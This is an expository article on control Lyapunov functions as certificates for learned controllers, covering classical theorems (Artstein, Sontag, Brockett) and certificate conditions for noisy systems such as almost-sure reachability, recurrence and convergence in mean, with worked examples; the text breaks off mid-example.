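# Control Lyapunov functions as certificates for learned controllers, and when noisy systems have none

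## Controllers, Lyapunov functions and noise

A control Lyapunov function assigns each state of a system a nonnegative number that some available action can always lower until the system reaches its goal. Engineers use these functions to design controllers and to prove that they work. The idea goes back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, who studied the stability of differential equations in the 1890s. Zvi Artstein and Eduardo Sontag extended it in the 1980s and 1990s to systems whose inputs can be chosen. Interest has grown again now that many controllers are neural networks, because nobody can tell from a network's parameters whether it will work everywhere.

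Noise complicates these proofs. Some noisy systems reach their goal with probability one, and yet no function of the usual kind can prove it.

### States, actions and policies

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at a given moment. For a pole balancing on a cart, these are the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. The action u is the controller's output, here the force on the cart. The dynamics f give the next state, f(x, u). A policy π is a rule that maps each state to an action. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) note that both fields use this set-up, although reinforcement learning usually treats the next state as a random draw and control theory treats it as the output of a fixed map plus a disturbance.

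Once the policy is fixed, the next state, f(x, π(x)), depends only on x. The system and policy together form the closed loop, and the sequence of states from a given start is a trajectory. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses the term "neural feedback system" for a closed loop whose policy is a neural network, and evaluates its trajectories by whether they reach a goal set and avoid unsafe states.

One way to check such a policy is to run it in simulation. If 10,000 runs from random starting states all succeed, standard statistics put the failure rate below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, but only for starting states drawn the same way as those in the test. A network can perform well at every tested state and still fail in a small region between them. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) describes a similar tradeoff, in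 which simulation handles large nonlinear systems better than formal proof does, but its conclusions depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions cover the real ones.

Test runs also have finitely many steps, while claims that a system will "eventually" reach its goal or "never" fail cover infinitely many. A run that has not reached the goal after 1,000 steps might reach it on the next, and a run that has stayed safe so far might be about to fail. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) therefore require more than good test results for cars, robots and power grids. They also require an inequality that holds at every state in a region and from which the behaviour of all trajectories follows. A certificate is a function, or set of functions, that satisfies such inequalities.

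### Lyapunov functions and control Lyapunov functions

Take a fixed policy, write g for its closed loop, and let the goal be the state 0, which g leaves where it is. A Lyapunov function for this closed loop is a continuous function V with V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 everywhere else, and

V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x other than 0.

A Lyapunov function is usually compared to energy. A pendulum with friction loses energy as it swings and ends up at rest, and we can know this without calculating its motion.

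The inequality covers only one step from one state, but it is enough to prove where whole trajectories go. The proof in Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, begins with the set of states where V is at most some level c. Since V never rises, a trajectory that starts in this set stays in it, so a system that starts close enough to the goal remains close. To show convergence, the proof uses the fact that the values of V along a trajectory fall and cannot go below zero, so they approach a limit. That alone does not make the limit zero, since 1 + 1/t falls forever and never gets below 1. If the limit were above zero, the trajectory would remain in a closed, bounded set of states that excludes the goal. On that set the one-step decrease V(x) − V(g(x)) is continuous and positive, so it has a smallest value γ above zero. V would then fall by at least γ at every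 step and eventually become negative, which is impossible, so the limit must be zero. For the result to cover all starting states, V must also grow without bound as the state moves away from the goal, which keeps the sets in the argument bounded.

Continuity and boundedness strengthen the condition from some decrease at each state to a decrease of at least γ at every state of the shell.

Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, writes that the method is strong because it settles stability without solving for the trajectories, and difficult because it requires finding a Lyapunov function V. There is no general recipe for finding V, and Vernade and colleagues describe constructing Lyapunov functions as hard work that takes skill and experience.

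The requirement on V so far assumes a given policy. If the policy is still to be chosen, the requirement becomes that for every x other than 0, *some* available action u gives V(f(x, u)) < V(x). Such a function is called a control Lyapunov function, or CLF. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) explains that a Lyapunov function proves that a particular closed loop is stable, while a CLF proves that some controller could stabilize the system.

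A CLF also helps to build that controller. At each state, it determines the set of actions that lower V. In the continuous-time setting that Dawson and colleagues treat, a policy stabilises the system if it always chooses from these sets and its action does not change too abruptly as the state changes. One common design starts from a policy with no guarantee, perhaps a neural network, and changes its action at each state by the smallest amount that brings it into the set.

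But a CLF alone is no evidence about an already trained network, because at some states the network may pick an action that raises V.

### A worked example

Consider a system with a single number as its state:

next x = 1.2x + u, with |u| at most 1.

The controller's goal is to bring the state x to 0. Without control, x grows by 20% at every step, and the controller can counter this by at most one unit per step. A candidate control Lyapunov function is V(x) = |x|.

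From a positive x, the controller can reach any point between 1.2x − 1 and 1.2x + 1. If x is at most 5/6, that interval contains 0, and the action u = −1.2x reaches 0 in one step. If x is larger, the best action is the full push u = −1, which leads to 1.2x − 1. This is smaller than x exactly when x < 5. Negative states mirror positive ones, so some action lowers V exactly when 0 < |x| < 5.

The point x = 5 is also where the controller can no longer bring the state to 0, because the full push only holds it in place. If the state starts beyond 5, at x = 5 + d with d > 0, the best action moves it to 1.2(5 + d) − 1 = 5 + 1.2d, so the excess over 5 grows by at least 20% a step whatever the controller does. From 4.9, the controller can reach 0 in 22 steps by using the full push until a smaller last step. After 22 full pushes from 5.1, the state is at about 10.5 and moving away faster with each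 step.

Hu and Lin (2001), in *Null Controllability*, call the set of states that bounded control can steer to the origin the null controllable region. Here it is the open interval from −5 to 5. *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003), the printed version of a 1989 lecture to control engineers, gives the general rule that if a system diverges when left alone, bounded control can stabilise it only locally. Stein illustrates this with a simulated controller for the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. The controller responded properly to small commands, but larger ones drove the control surfaces to their speed limit, and a very slight further increase made the aircraft diverge. Stein connects this with the prototype of the Saab Gripen fighter, which crashed on landing in February 1989 during one of its first test flights. Media reports at the time blamed control laws that became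 unstable when the surfaces reached their speed limit, though the official conclusions were not yet out. Test runs for 1.2x + u could likewise all succeed if they only used starts up to 4.5.

The example also shows the difference between a CLF and a Lyapunov function. On the interval from −5 to 5, |x| is a CLF. It is also a Lyapunov function on the whole interval for the policy u = −0.5x, capped at one unit in either direction. The closed loop is 0.7x as long as |x| is at most 2, and beyond that the policy applies the full unit toward 0. The weaker policy u = −0.1x gives the closed loop 1.1x, so |x| rises from every state but 0. This failure is due to the policy, since the system and the function are the same in both cases.

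A candidate V can fail at a state where control is still possible. Suppose V has a dip at x = 3 and is higher everywhere else between 2.6 and 4.6. From 3, the state can only move to somewhere in that range in one step, so no action lowers V. The condition fails at 3, even though the controller can still get from 3 to 0. The separate calculation with d was therefore needed to show that 5 is a limit of the system rather than a result of choosing |x| as V.

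### Adding noise

Real systems are subject to wind, friction and faulty sensors. A noisy model adds a random disturbance w, drawn anew at each step: next x = f(x, u, w). Once the policy is fixed, the closed loop is a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state.

With noise, the next value of V is random, so "V decreases" is usually taken to mean that its expected value decreases, where the expected value is the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The drift of V at a state is the expected one-step change, E[V(next state)] − V(state). Suppose that V is 4 now and that the next step takes it to 3 with probability 0.9 and to 10 with probability 0.1. The expected next value is 3.7 and the drift is −0.3, even though V more than doubles with probability 0.1. Negative drift therefore guarantees much less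 about any single trajectory than a Lyapunov function does, but checking it still requires only the one-step dynamics and the distribution of the disturbance.

The goals change as well. An event happens almost surely if it has probability one. Someone who tosses a fair coin forever will almost surely get heads, although an endless run of tails is logically possible. The hitting time of a set is the first time the state is in it, and *Complete Certificates for Temporal Specifications on Stochastic Differential Equations* (Kordabad, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) sets it to infinity if the state never gets there. *On Certificates for Almost Sure Reachability in Stochastic Systems* (Kordabad, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) studies almost sure reachability, which holds when the hitting time of the goal set is finite with probability one from every initial state. This property does not limit how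 long the system takes to reach the goal or require it to stay there. Staying may be impossible. For example, if 1.2x + u is subject to noise of unlimited size, some disturbance will eventually push the state past 5.

The main tool for such questions is the supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is at most its present value. If the two are always equal, it is also called a martingale. A gambler's fortune is a supermartingale when no game favours the gambler, and a martingale when every game is fair. If V has drift at most zero at every state, its values along a trajectory form a supermartingale.

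A supermartingale that cannot go below zero is unlikely ever to get very high. Jean Ville proved the precise statement in 1939, as *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) recounts. If a nonnegative supermartingale starts at V0, then

P(it ever reaches L) ≤ V0/L.

*SCARCE* (2026) includes a short proof that freezes the process when it first reaches L, or at a fixed time N if that comes sooner. Freezing cannot raise the expected value, so the expected frozen value is at most V0. The frozen value is at least L on trajectories that reach L by time N, and at least zero on the others. Its expected value is therefore at least L times the probability of reaching L by time N, so that probability is at most V0/L. The bound does not depend on N, so it also holds with no time limit.

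Suppose a gambler starts with one unit, plays fair games and never bets more than they have. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%, whatever the betting scheme. If the gambler bets one unit at a time and stops at 0 or 100, the chance is exactly 1%. If the gambler bets everything each time, passing 100 takes seven wins in a row, which has a chance of 1 in 128. With unlimited credit, a gambler who bets one unit at a time reaches 100 almost surely. The inequality no longer applies because the fortune can go below zero.

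Markov's inequality gives the same 1% bound on the chance of holding 100 units at one particular moment, such as after the fiftieth game. Ville's inequality bounds the chance of this ever happening, which is necessary for a safety claim. If V starts at 1, has drift at most zero everywhere and is at least 100 on every unsafe state, the system has at most a 1% chance of ever becoming unsafe.

### When no certificate turns up

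A certificate rule is sound if the existence of a certificate implies the property, and complete if the property implies that a certificate exists. Every rule in use has to be sound, so a valid certificate proves the property. A failed search is harder to interpret. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown" for a candidate V and a given policy. "Falsified" means that the inequality fails at some state, which rules out this V for this policy, but the policy may still have the property.

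The controller may indeed be bad. *Sum-of-Squares Certificates for Almost-Sure Reachability of Stochastic Polynomial Systems* (Kordabad, Majumdar and Soudjani, 2025) analyses a closed loop in which the next state is x + x²w, with w uniform between −1 and 1 and the interval from −2 to 2 as the goal. If |x| starts above 4, then with probability at least e⁻², about 13%, it more than doubles at every step forever. The system therefore does not reach its goal almost surely, and no valid certificate can show that it does.

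The search may instead have been too narrow. Programs look for certificates within a template, a family of functions such as the quadratics, and can miss one that lies outside it. For example, a random walk whose steps are uniform between −1 and 1 almost surely comes within distance 2 of the origin. The 2025 paper on almost sure reachability proves this using |x|, whose drift is zero when the walk is more than one unit from the origin. It also shows that no quadratic can replace |x|, because the expected value of every candidate quadratic rises at each step.

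A controller can also reach the goal with probability one when no certificate of the kind sought exists in any family of functions. The same random walk is an example if the certificate must decrease uniformly, meaning that V is nonnegative and its drift is at most −ε everywhere outside the goal, for some fixed ε > 0. Such a V would bound the average time to the goal by V0/ε, where V0 is the value of V at the start, but the walk's average time from a distant start is infinite.

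## When a control Lyapunov function exists without noise

Most of the classical theory of control Lyapunov functions concerns noise-free systems in continuous time. The dynamics f then give the velocity of the state, dx/dt = f(x, u), and V changes at the rate

dV/dt = ∇V(x)·f(x, u),

where ∇V(x), the gradient, is the vector of V's partial derivatives. V is a CLF if, at every state other than the goal 0, some action makes this rate negative. The conditions on the values of V are the same as in discrete time, and the actions it requires must stay bounded on any bounded set of states.

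### Artstein's theorem

In many mechanical systems the action enters the dynamics linearly, as a force does in Newton's second law. Control theorists call a system control-affine if it has the form

dx/dt = g0(x) + u1g1(x) + … + umgm(x).

Zvi Artstein proved in 1983 that a control-affine system has a differentiable CLF if and only if some regular policy stabilises it. Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, calls a policy regular if it is locally Lipschitz away from the goal, which means that near any other state, the change in the action is at most proportional to the change in the state.

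Half of the theorem follows from older work. If a regular policy stabilises the system, converse theorems by José Luis Massera and Jaroslav Kurzweil provide a smooth Lyapunov function for the closed loop. That function is also a CLF because the policy's action lowers its value.

The other half starts from a CLF and has to pick, at each state, one of the actions that lower it, without sudden jumps between states. This works because, at a fixed state, dV/dt is a constant plus a linear function of u. If two actions lower V, so does any average of them, and a policy can therefore blend the choices made at neighbouring states. Sontag gives a system that is not control-affine and for which blending fails:

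dx1/dt = u2u3, dx2/dt = u1u3, dx3/dt = u1u2.

Here x1² + x2² + x3² is a smooth CLF, but no regular policy stabilises the system. The dynamics contain only products of two inputs, so the actions u and −u have the same effect. Their average is zero, which leaves the state unchanged.

A regular policy can be discontinuous at the goal, and some systems require this. Take dx/dt = x + |x|u with V = x²/2. For positive x, V falls only if u is below −1, and for negative x only if u is above 1, however close x is to 0. Every stabilising policy therefore jumps as the state crosses the goal. The small control property excludes such cases by requiring that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, at every state other than the goal and within δ of it, some action of magnitude less than ε lowers V. A control-affine system has a differentiable CLF with this property exactly when it has a regular stabilising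 policy that is also continuous at the goal.

Some systems can be stabilised by a continuous policy but not by a smooth neural network. For example, the policy u = −∛(2x) stabilises the system dx/dt = x + u³ by turning it into dx/dt = −x. No policy that is differentiable at 0 can stabilise this system, because near 0 u would shrink in proportion to x, making u³ too small to cancel x.

### Sontag's formula

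Artstein's proof shows that a policy exists but does not construct one. Sontag (1989), in *A 'universal' construction of Artstein's theorem on nonlinear stabilization*, supplied an explicit formula. With a single input, let a(x) = ∇V(x)·g0(x) and b(x) = ∇V(x)·g1(x), so that dV/dt = a + bu. Where b is zero, the action has no influence on dV/dt. V therefore meets the decrease condition exactly when a < 0 at every such state other than the goal. The formula is

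u = −(a + √(a² + b⁴))/b where b ≠ 0, and u = 0 where b = 0.

Substituting Sontag's formula, u = −(a + √(a² + b⁴))/b, into dV/dt = a + bu gives dV/dt = −√(a² + b⁴), which is negative everywhere except at the goal. Away from the goal, u stays bounded as b approaches zero, because a is negative there and the numerator shrinks like b⁴/(2|a|), so u also goes to zero.

Consider dx/dt = x³ + u. Without control, a state that starts at 1 runs off to infinity in half a unit of time. With V = x²/2, the two terms are a = x⁴ and b = x, and the formula gives

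u = −x³ − x√(x⁴ + 1).

The closed loop is dx/dt = −x√(x⁴ + 1), so x goes to 0 from every starting state. The action is about −2.4 at x = 1 and −16.2 at x = 2. If the dynamics are −x³ + u instead, the formula gives the same closed loop but an action of only −0.25 at x = 2, because the system moves towards 0 by itself.

The fourth power of b under the root makes the policy continuous at the goal whenever V has the small control property. For dx/dt = u and V = x²/2, the formula gives u = −x, whereas b² under the root would give −1 for positive x and +1 for negative x. Sontag derives the formula from an optimal control problem that penalizes large actions relatively more when b is small, as it is near the goal. The version with b² also lowers V at every state except the goal, and Kellett (2015), in *Complete Lyapunov Functions and Control*, prints it under Sontag's name.

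The actions in this formula can be arbitrarily large. *Universal formulas for feedback stabilization with respect to Minkowski balls* (2000) gives similar formulas for actions restricted to certain bounded sets. None of these formulas helps find V. Hirschorn and Lewis (2006), in *An example with interesting controllability and stabilisation properties*, describe much of the literature on stabilisation as a search for classes of systems for which one can write down a CLF.

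### The Brockett integrator

A shopping cart with fixed back wheels can roll and turn but cannot slide sideways. It can still reach a spot directly to its side by manoeuvring, as a driver does when parking. Sontag shows that a change of coordinates turns the equations of such a cart into the Brockett integrator, named after Roger Brockett:

dx1/dt = u1, dx2/dt = u2, dx3/dt = x1u2 − x2u1.

The controller can move x1 and x2 freely, but it can change x3 only by moving them. When the point (x1, x2) goes once around a closed loop, x3 increases by twice the enclosed area if the loop is anticlockwise and decreases by the same amount if it is clockwise. From (0, 0, 1), one clockwise circle of radius 0.4 brings the state almost exactly to 0, since 2π × 0.4² is about 1. From any other state, the controller can first take x1 and x2 straight to zero, which leaves x3 unchanged, and then trace a loop of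 the right size and direction.

The natural candidate V = x1² + x2² + x3² is not a CLF for this system. Nishimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2017) point out in *Stochastic Asymptotic Stabilizers for Deterministic Input-Affine Systems based on Stochastic Control* that dV/dt is zero for every action wherever x1 = x2 = 0. At (0, 0, 1), for instance, the controller can only move the state horizontally, and the surface V = 1 is horizontal there.

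Other smooth functions fail too, for a reason Brockett found in 1983. His condition is that if a regular policy that is continuous at the goal stabilises a system, then states and actions close to zero must produce every sufficiently small velocity. The integrator cannot produce the velocity (0, 0, ε) for any nonzero ε, because keeping x1 and x2 still requires u1 = u2 = 0, which also keeps x3 still.

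Brockett's proof uses a Lyapunov function V for the closed loop. On the boundary of the set where V is at most c, every velocity points inwards. If we subtract a small constant vector p from the velocity at every state, the velocities on the boundary still point inwards, so trajectories of the modified system cannot leave the set. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees a state in the set where the modified velocity is zero. The original velocity at that state is p, so every small enough vector is the closed loop's velocity at some state.

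The condition rules out continuous policies for the integrator, and Sontag's formula shows that the integrator has no smooth CLF either. The integrator stands still when the action is zero, so a is zero everywhere and the formula for several inputs reduces to ui = −∇V·gi. This policy is continuous at the goal, where ∇V is zero. A smooth CLF would therefore yield a continuous policy, which contradicts the condition.

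Enlarging the goal to a small ball, as designers of neural certificates often do to avoid numerical trouble near 0, does not get around Brockett's condition. *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety* (2021) extends the condition from points to compact sets with a nonzero Euler characteristic, a topological number that equals 1 for a ball. The integrator fails the extended condition for the same reason as before.

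Some systems satisfy Brockett's condition and still have no continuous stabilising policy. In an example by Artstein, the state can only move along the horizontal axis or along circles that touch that axis at the goal. Convergence requires a negative action at (1, 0) and a positive one at (−1, 0). On any path between these points that avoids the goal, a continuous policy must be zero somewhere, and a state that starts there never moves. Jean-Michel Coron later found a stronger necessary condition. According to *Relationships Between Necessary Conditions for Feedback Stabilizability* (2023), every system that satisfies Coron's condition also satisfies Brockett's, but the converse is false.

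### CLFs with kinks

A system is asymptotically controllable if, from each starting state, some control signal takes it to the goal, with only small detours and bounded actions when the start is near the goal. The integrator has this property. In 1983 Sontag proved that a system is asymptotically controllable exactly when it has a continuous CLF, if the definition of a CLF does not require a gradient.

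The proof takes V(x) to be the lowest total cost of reaching the goal from x, for a running cost that is positive everywhere except at the goal. V decreases along the lowest-cost route. But two routes can have equal costs, as when a driver can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or on the right. V is the smaller of the two routes' costs, so its graph has a ridge where they are equal. V has no gradient at the ridge, although it falls on either side. The definition of a nonsmooth CLF therefore uses one-sided rates of change, such as the lower Dini derivative, which measures how fast V starts to change when the state moves in a given direction.

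For the integrator, Osinenko, Yaremenko and Malaniya (2022), in *On stochastic stabilization via non-smooth control Lyapunov functions*, use

L(x) = x1² + x2² + 2x3² − 2|x3|√(x1² + x2²).

If r is the distance from the x3 axis, this equals (r − |x3|)² + x3², so L is zero only at the goal. At (0, 0, 1), where no control can immediately decrease x1² + x2² + x3², L is 2. A sideways move of 0.1 in any direction lowers it to 1.81. For a given x3, L is smallest at r = |x3|. This fits the way the system has to move, because the state must first leave the axis and then circle around it to reduce x3.

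Another option is to keep V smooth and weaken the inequality. Motta and Rampazzo (2018), in *Asymptotic Controllability and Lyapunov-like Functions Determined by Lie Brackets*, do this by allowing for the net motion from alternating between actions. If the integrator starts at (0, 0, 1) and (x1, x2) traces a clockwise square with sides of 0.1, x3 falls by 0.02, which lowers x1² + x2² + x3², although no single action lowers that sum at the start. Motta and Rampazzo prove that the weaker inequality still implies asymptotic controllability and give examples that have no standard smooth CLF.

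### Holding the action between samples

A policy built from a nonsmooth CLF usually switches abruptly at the ridges, and a differential equation with abrupt switches may have no solution. For example, if dx/dt is −1 for x ≥ 0 and +1 for x < 0, a state that starts at 0 can neither stay there nor leave. Rifford (2002) showed that in control-affine systems the switches can be limited to a closed set of measure zero, but they cannot always be removed.

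Clarke, Ledyaev, Sontag and Subbotin solved this problem in 1997 with sample-and-hold control, which is also how digital controllers work. The controller measures the state, computes an action and holds it constant until the next sample. Because the action is constant over each interval, the trajectory is well defined. They proved that every asymptotically controllable system has a policy that stabilises it in this way.

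To choose an action at a state x, the controller first finds a nearby state y with a low value of V by minimising V(y) + |y − x|²/(2λ²) over y. The second term penalises distance, so a small λ keeps y close to x. The controller then picks the action whose velocity points most strongly from x towards y. For the integrator at (0, 0, 1), the minimising states y form a ring around the x3 axis, and the controller can use any of them.

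The controller is guaranteed to bring the state near the goal, but not exactly to it. For any starting radius K and any target radius ε, however small, a short enough sampling interval lets the controller bring every state within K of the goal to within ε and keep it there. Near the goal, an action held between samples can overshoot, so a smaller ε generally needs faster sampling.

Sampling too fast can also cause failure if the measurements have errors. In Artstein's example, a state at the top of a circle can go down either side. If the true state is slightly to the left of the top but the measurement puts it to the right, the controller sends it back over the top, and repeated errors like this can keep it there. The controller can prevent this by holding each action long enough for the state to get clear of the top. Sontag states a theorem in which the permitted measurement error is proportional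 to the shortest sampling interval. Only systems with a continuously differentiable CLF have policies that tolerate a fixed small error however fast the sampling.

### Adding bounded noise

Osinenko and colleagues extend the sample-and-hold theorem to systems with random disturbances. They assume that:

- the disturbance never exceeds a fixed bound;
- the system without the disturbance has a CLF, which may have kinks;
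- on every ball around the goal, the dynamics and the strength of the noise are bounded, and both the dynamics and the CLF are Lipschitz in the state;
- the controller's choice of action comes within a fixed tolerance of the best one;
- the disturbance bound, the sampling interval and this tolerance are small enough for the region of starting states.

Under these assumptions, every trajectory from a ball of radius R ends up, with probability one, within a smaller radius r of the goal. The radius r can be any value between 0 and R if the three quantities in the last assumption are small enough. The team tested the method by parking a small wheeled robot, using the function L above. At a given noise level, faster sampling brought only limited improvement.

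The result holds with probability one because the proof makes the decrease in V large enough to outweigh the largest possible disturbance. The proof therefore does not apply to systems with large disturbances that cancel out on average.

For Brownian noise, which is unbounded, Osinenko and colleagues require a V with continuous second derivatives, and they bound only the average distance from the goal. Second derivatives matter because random motion in both directions lowers the expected value of V where its graph curves downwards and raises it where the graph curves upwards. Nishimura and colleagues use this effect for the integrator by adding noise to the action. Their V curves downwards on either side of the x3 axis, so random sideways motion lowers its expected value there. A continuous policy combined with this noise makes the state converge to the goal with probability one.

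### Neural networks as CLFs

Many works, including *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, train neural networks as certificates. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) is a recent example for CLFs. A network with smooth activation functions, such as tanh, is a smooth function of the state. No such network, of any size or with any weights, can be a CLF for the continuous-time integrator. Training may shrink the region where the CLF inequality fails, but it cannot remove that region.

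This is consistent with the fact that networks can approximate almost any function. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022), for example, proves that networks with one hidden layer and continuously differentiable activations can come arbitrarily close in value to any Lipschitz function on a bounded region, but the CLF inequality depends on the function's slope. Suppose we replace √(x1² + x2²) in L by √(x1² + x2² + 0.0001). L then changes by at most 0.02|x3|, but its sharp peak across the x3 axis becomes a rounded top. At the top, the slope in every horizontal direction is zero, so no action gives V a negative rate of change.

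Networks with ReLU activations avoid this obstacle because they are piecewise linear and can have ridges. But both kinds of network are continuous, so neither can stabilise the continuous-time integrator when used as a policy. Because the policy fails, no certificate exists for the closed loop, and even a search over every possible function would not find one. The policy needs an abrupt switch or an additional input, such as time. Coron showed that continuous policies that also depend on time can stabilise a broad class of systems that stand still without control, including the integrator.

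### Discrete time

Kellett and Teel (2004) proved in *Discrete-time asymptotic controllability implies smooth control-Lyapunov function* that asymptotic controllability is enough for a smooth CLF to exist in discrete time. Asymptotic controllability means that from every starting state, some sequence of actions brings the state to the goal, with detours that are small when the start is near the goal. The goal can be a general closed set instead of a point. They describe the system by the set of all next states that the available actions can produce, and prove that some smooth V is lower at one or more of those states than at the current state. Their earlier continuous-time theorem, in *Uniform asymptotic controllability to a set implies locally Lipschitz control-Lyapunov function* (2000), provides only a locally Lipschitz function.

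The difference arises because the discrete-time inequality compares V at two separate states and does not involve its slope. If a continuous V can fall by at least m in one step from every state of some region, then any smooth function that stays within m/3 of V can still fall by at least m/3. For example, the rounded version of L has value 1.98 and zero horizontal slope at (0, 0, 1). If the controller holds one action until the state has moved 0.1 sideways, the value drops to about 1.81.

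Continuous policies face the same limit in discrete time. With the action held constant over each step, the integrator still cannot change x3 while leaving x1 and x2 unchanged, and a version of Brockett's fixed-point argument applies to steps as well as to velocities. The sampled integrator therefore has a smooth CLF, but no policy network with tanh or ReLU activations can make it converge to 0 from all nearby states while keeping it close to 0 when it starts close. A controller can avoid this limit by searching at each step for the action that minimizes the next value of V, because that action can jump as the state changes. The closed loop is then discontinuous, and some discontinuous systems are stable but have no continuous Lyapunov function.

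## Choosing what to prove when the system is noisy

Without noise, a single Lyapunov function proves both that a state near the goal stays near it and that every trajectory converges to it. With noise, one property may hold without the other. A state can reach its goal with certainty and then leave again, and its average distance from the goal can shrink to zero while every trajectory keeps jumping away. Each property has its own inequality, so a designer has to choose which property the controller needs before looking for a certificate.

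### Six properties and their inequalities

In the table, V is a nonnegative function of the state, and the policy is fixed. If the policy has not been chosen, V must be a stochastic CLF, meaning that at each state some available action meets the drift condition. The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary.

| Property | Meaning | Conditions that prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Stability in probability | The chance of ever leaving a given ball around the goal is as small as we like if the start is close enough | V is continuous, zero at the goal and above some positive number outside each ball around it; drift ≤ 0 everywhere |
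| Convergence in mean | The average distance to the goal tends to zero | V is at least the distance to the goal; E[V(next state)] ≤ cV(state) everywhere, for one c < 1 |
| Almost sure reachability | From every start, the state enters the goal with probability one | A drift function, which grows without bound and has drift ≤ 0 outside the goal, together with a variant function, which shows a repeated chance of progress |
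| Finite expected time | From every start, the average time to the goal is finite | Drift ≤ −ε everywhere outside the goal, for one ε > 0 |
| Recurrence | From every start, the state visits the goal infinitely often with probability one | The same pair as for almost sure reachability |
| Reach-avoid with probability at least p | The state reaches the goal before any unsafe state, with at least this probability | V ≤ 1 at the start and V ≥ 1/(1 − p) at unsafe states; drift ≤ −ε outside the goal wherever V ≤ 1/(1 − p) |

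Under the conditions for stability in probability, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the state ever leaves a ball around the goal. If V is at least m outside the ball, that chance is at most V0/m, which is small for starts near the goal. The conditions don't require the state to move towards the goal, so a system that stands still meets them. *Suboptimal Stabilizing Controllers for Linearly Solvable System* (Leong, Horowitz and Burdick, 2015) gives the continuous-time version, in which some action must make the expected rate of change of V at most zero. If a time-independent policy makes that rate strictly negative away from the goal, the probability that the state converges to the goal also approaches one as the start approaches the goal.

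Uniform decrease, the condition for finite expected time, also proves almost sure reachability. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) restates this theorem for continuous V, which the literature calls a ranking supermartingale. The fixed ε is essential. Suppose the state is a whole number and the goal is 0. From n ≥ 1 the system jumps to 0 with probability 1/(n + 1)² and otherwise moves to n + 1. Let V be 0 at the goal and 1 elsewhere. Its drift at n is −1/(n + 1)², which is negative at every state outside the goal. But from 1 the system misses the goal forever with probability

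(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2.

The drift weakens as the state goes to infinity, and V does not grow there, so it does not prevent the state from escaping. Chatterjee and Lygeros (2013) point out in *Stability and performance of stochastic predictive control* that the conclusion depends on how the drift varies with the state, unlike in the noise-free theory.

### Which property implies which

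Finite expected time to reach the target implies almost sure reachability, because a positive chance of never arriving would make the expected time infinite. The converse is false, since the earlier random walk with uniform steps reaches its target almost surely but has infinite expected time.

Almost sure reachability and recurrence are equivalent in discrete time, provided reachability holds from every initial state. After the state visits the goal, its position one step later is another initial state, from which it again reaches the goal with probability one. Reachability from only some initial states is not enough, since a drone might be certain to reach its delivery point from the depot, then fly away and never return.

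In continuous time, whether recurrence is detected also depends on when the state is sampled. Brownian motion returns to 0 at arbitrarily large times, but if the positive sampling times are listed in advance, it is almost surely not exactly at 0 at any of them. A certificate for the sampled states would therefore miss the recurrence. Kordabad and colleagues solve this by recording, with each sample, which goal sets the trajectory has touched since the previous sample. This record preserves recurrence exactly for every sampling period.

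Convergence in mean implies convergence in probability. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the state is more than r from the goal at step t is at most the average distance at that step divided by r, which tends to zero. The state therefore almost surely enters every ball around the goal, since a trajectory that never enters the ball is outside it at every step.

Convergence in mean does not imply almost sure convergence, however. Suppose that a fault at step t has probability 1/t, independently of earlier faults. A fault puts the state at distance 1 from the goal for that step, and otherwise the state is at the goal. The average distance is 1/t, which tends to zero. The chance of no fault from step 100 to step 9,900 is

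99/100 × 100/101 × … × 9,899/9,900 = 99/9,900 = 1%.

Extending the period takes this chance to zero, and the same calculation works from any later step. There is almost surely always another fault, so almost no trajectory converges. (The step count has to be part of the state to make this a Markov chain.)

The table's inequality for convergence in mean also implies almost sure convergence. If the expected value of V shrinks by the factor c at every step, it is at most cᵗV0 after t steps. Ville's inequality, applied from step t onwards, then shows that the probability of V reaching r at or after step t is at most cᵗV0/r. This bound tends to zero as t grows, for every positive r, so the state converges almost surely. In the example with faults, no V satisfies the inequality for convergence in mean.

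Reaching the goal quickly does not imply convergence in mean either. Suppose the goal is 0 and the state x moves to either 3x or 0, each with probability 1/2. The average distance from the goal grows by 50% at every step, although a nonzero state reaches 0 after two steps on average and stays there. The function |x| therefore has positive drift away from the goal. A function that equals 2 away from the goal and 0 at it has drift −1 until the state arrives, and dividing its initial value by the size of the drift gives the exact expected time, 2/1 = 2.

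Stability in probability becomes much stronger when combined with recurrence. If the state keeps returning to a small ball around the goal, and each return gives it at least a 99% chance of never leaving a larger ball again, then it almost surely ends up staying in the larger ball forever. Teel, Hespanha and Subbaraman (2012), in *A converse Lyapunov theorem for asymptotic stability in probability*, define asymptotic stability in probability as stability in probability plus recurrence to every neighbourhood of the goal, where the goal is a closed and bounded set. They prove that, under mild conditions, every such system has a continuous V whose expected value falls at every state outside the goal. V need not fall by a fixed percentage, so a search restricted to geometric decrease can fail on a system that has this property.

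### Noise that persists at the goal

All of this is easiest when the noise vanishes at the goal. For example, suppose the next state is 0.5x + 0.5xw, where x is the current state and the disturbance w has mean 0 and variance 1. The expected next value of x² is 0.25x² + 0.25x² = 0.5x², so V = x² halves on average at every step and the state converges to 0 almost surely. Noise proportional to the state is a reasonable model of, say, a motor whose errors grow with the force it applies. Leong and colleagues similarly assume that the noise vanishes at the origin.

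Wind and sensor errors do not stop when the state reaches its target. Take

next x = 0.5x + w,

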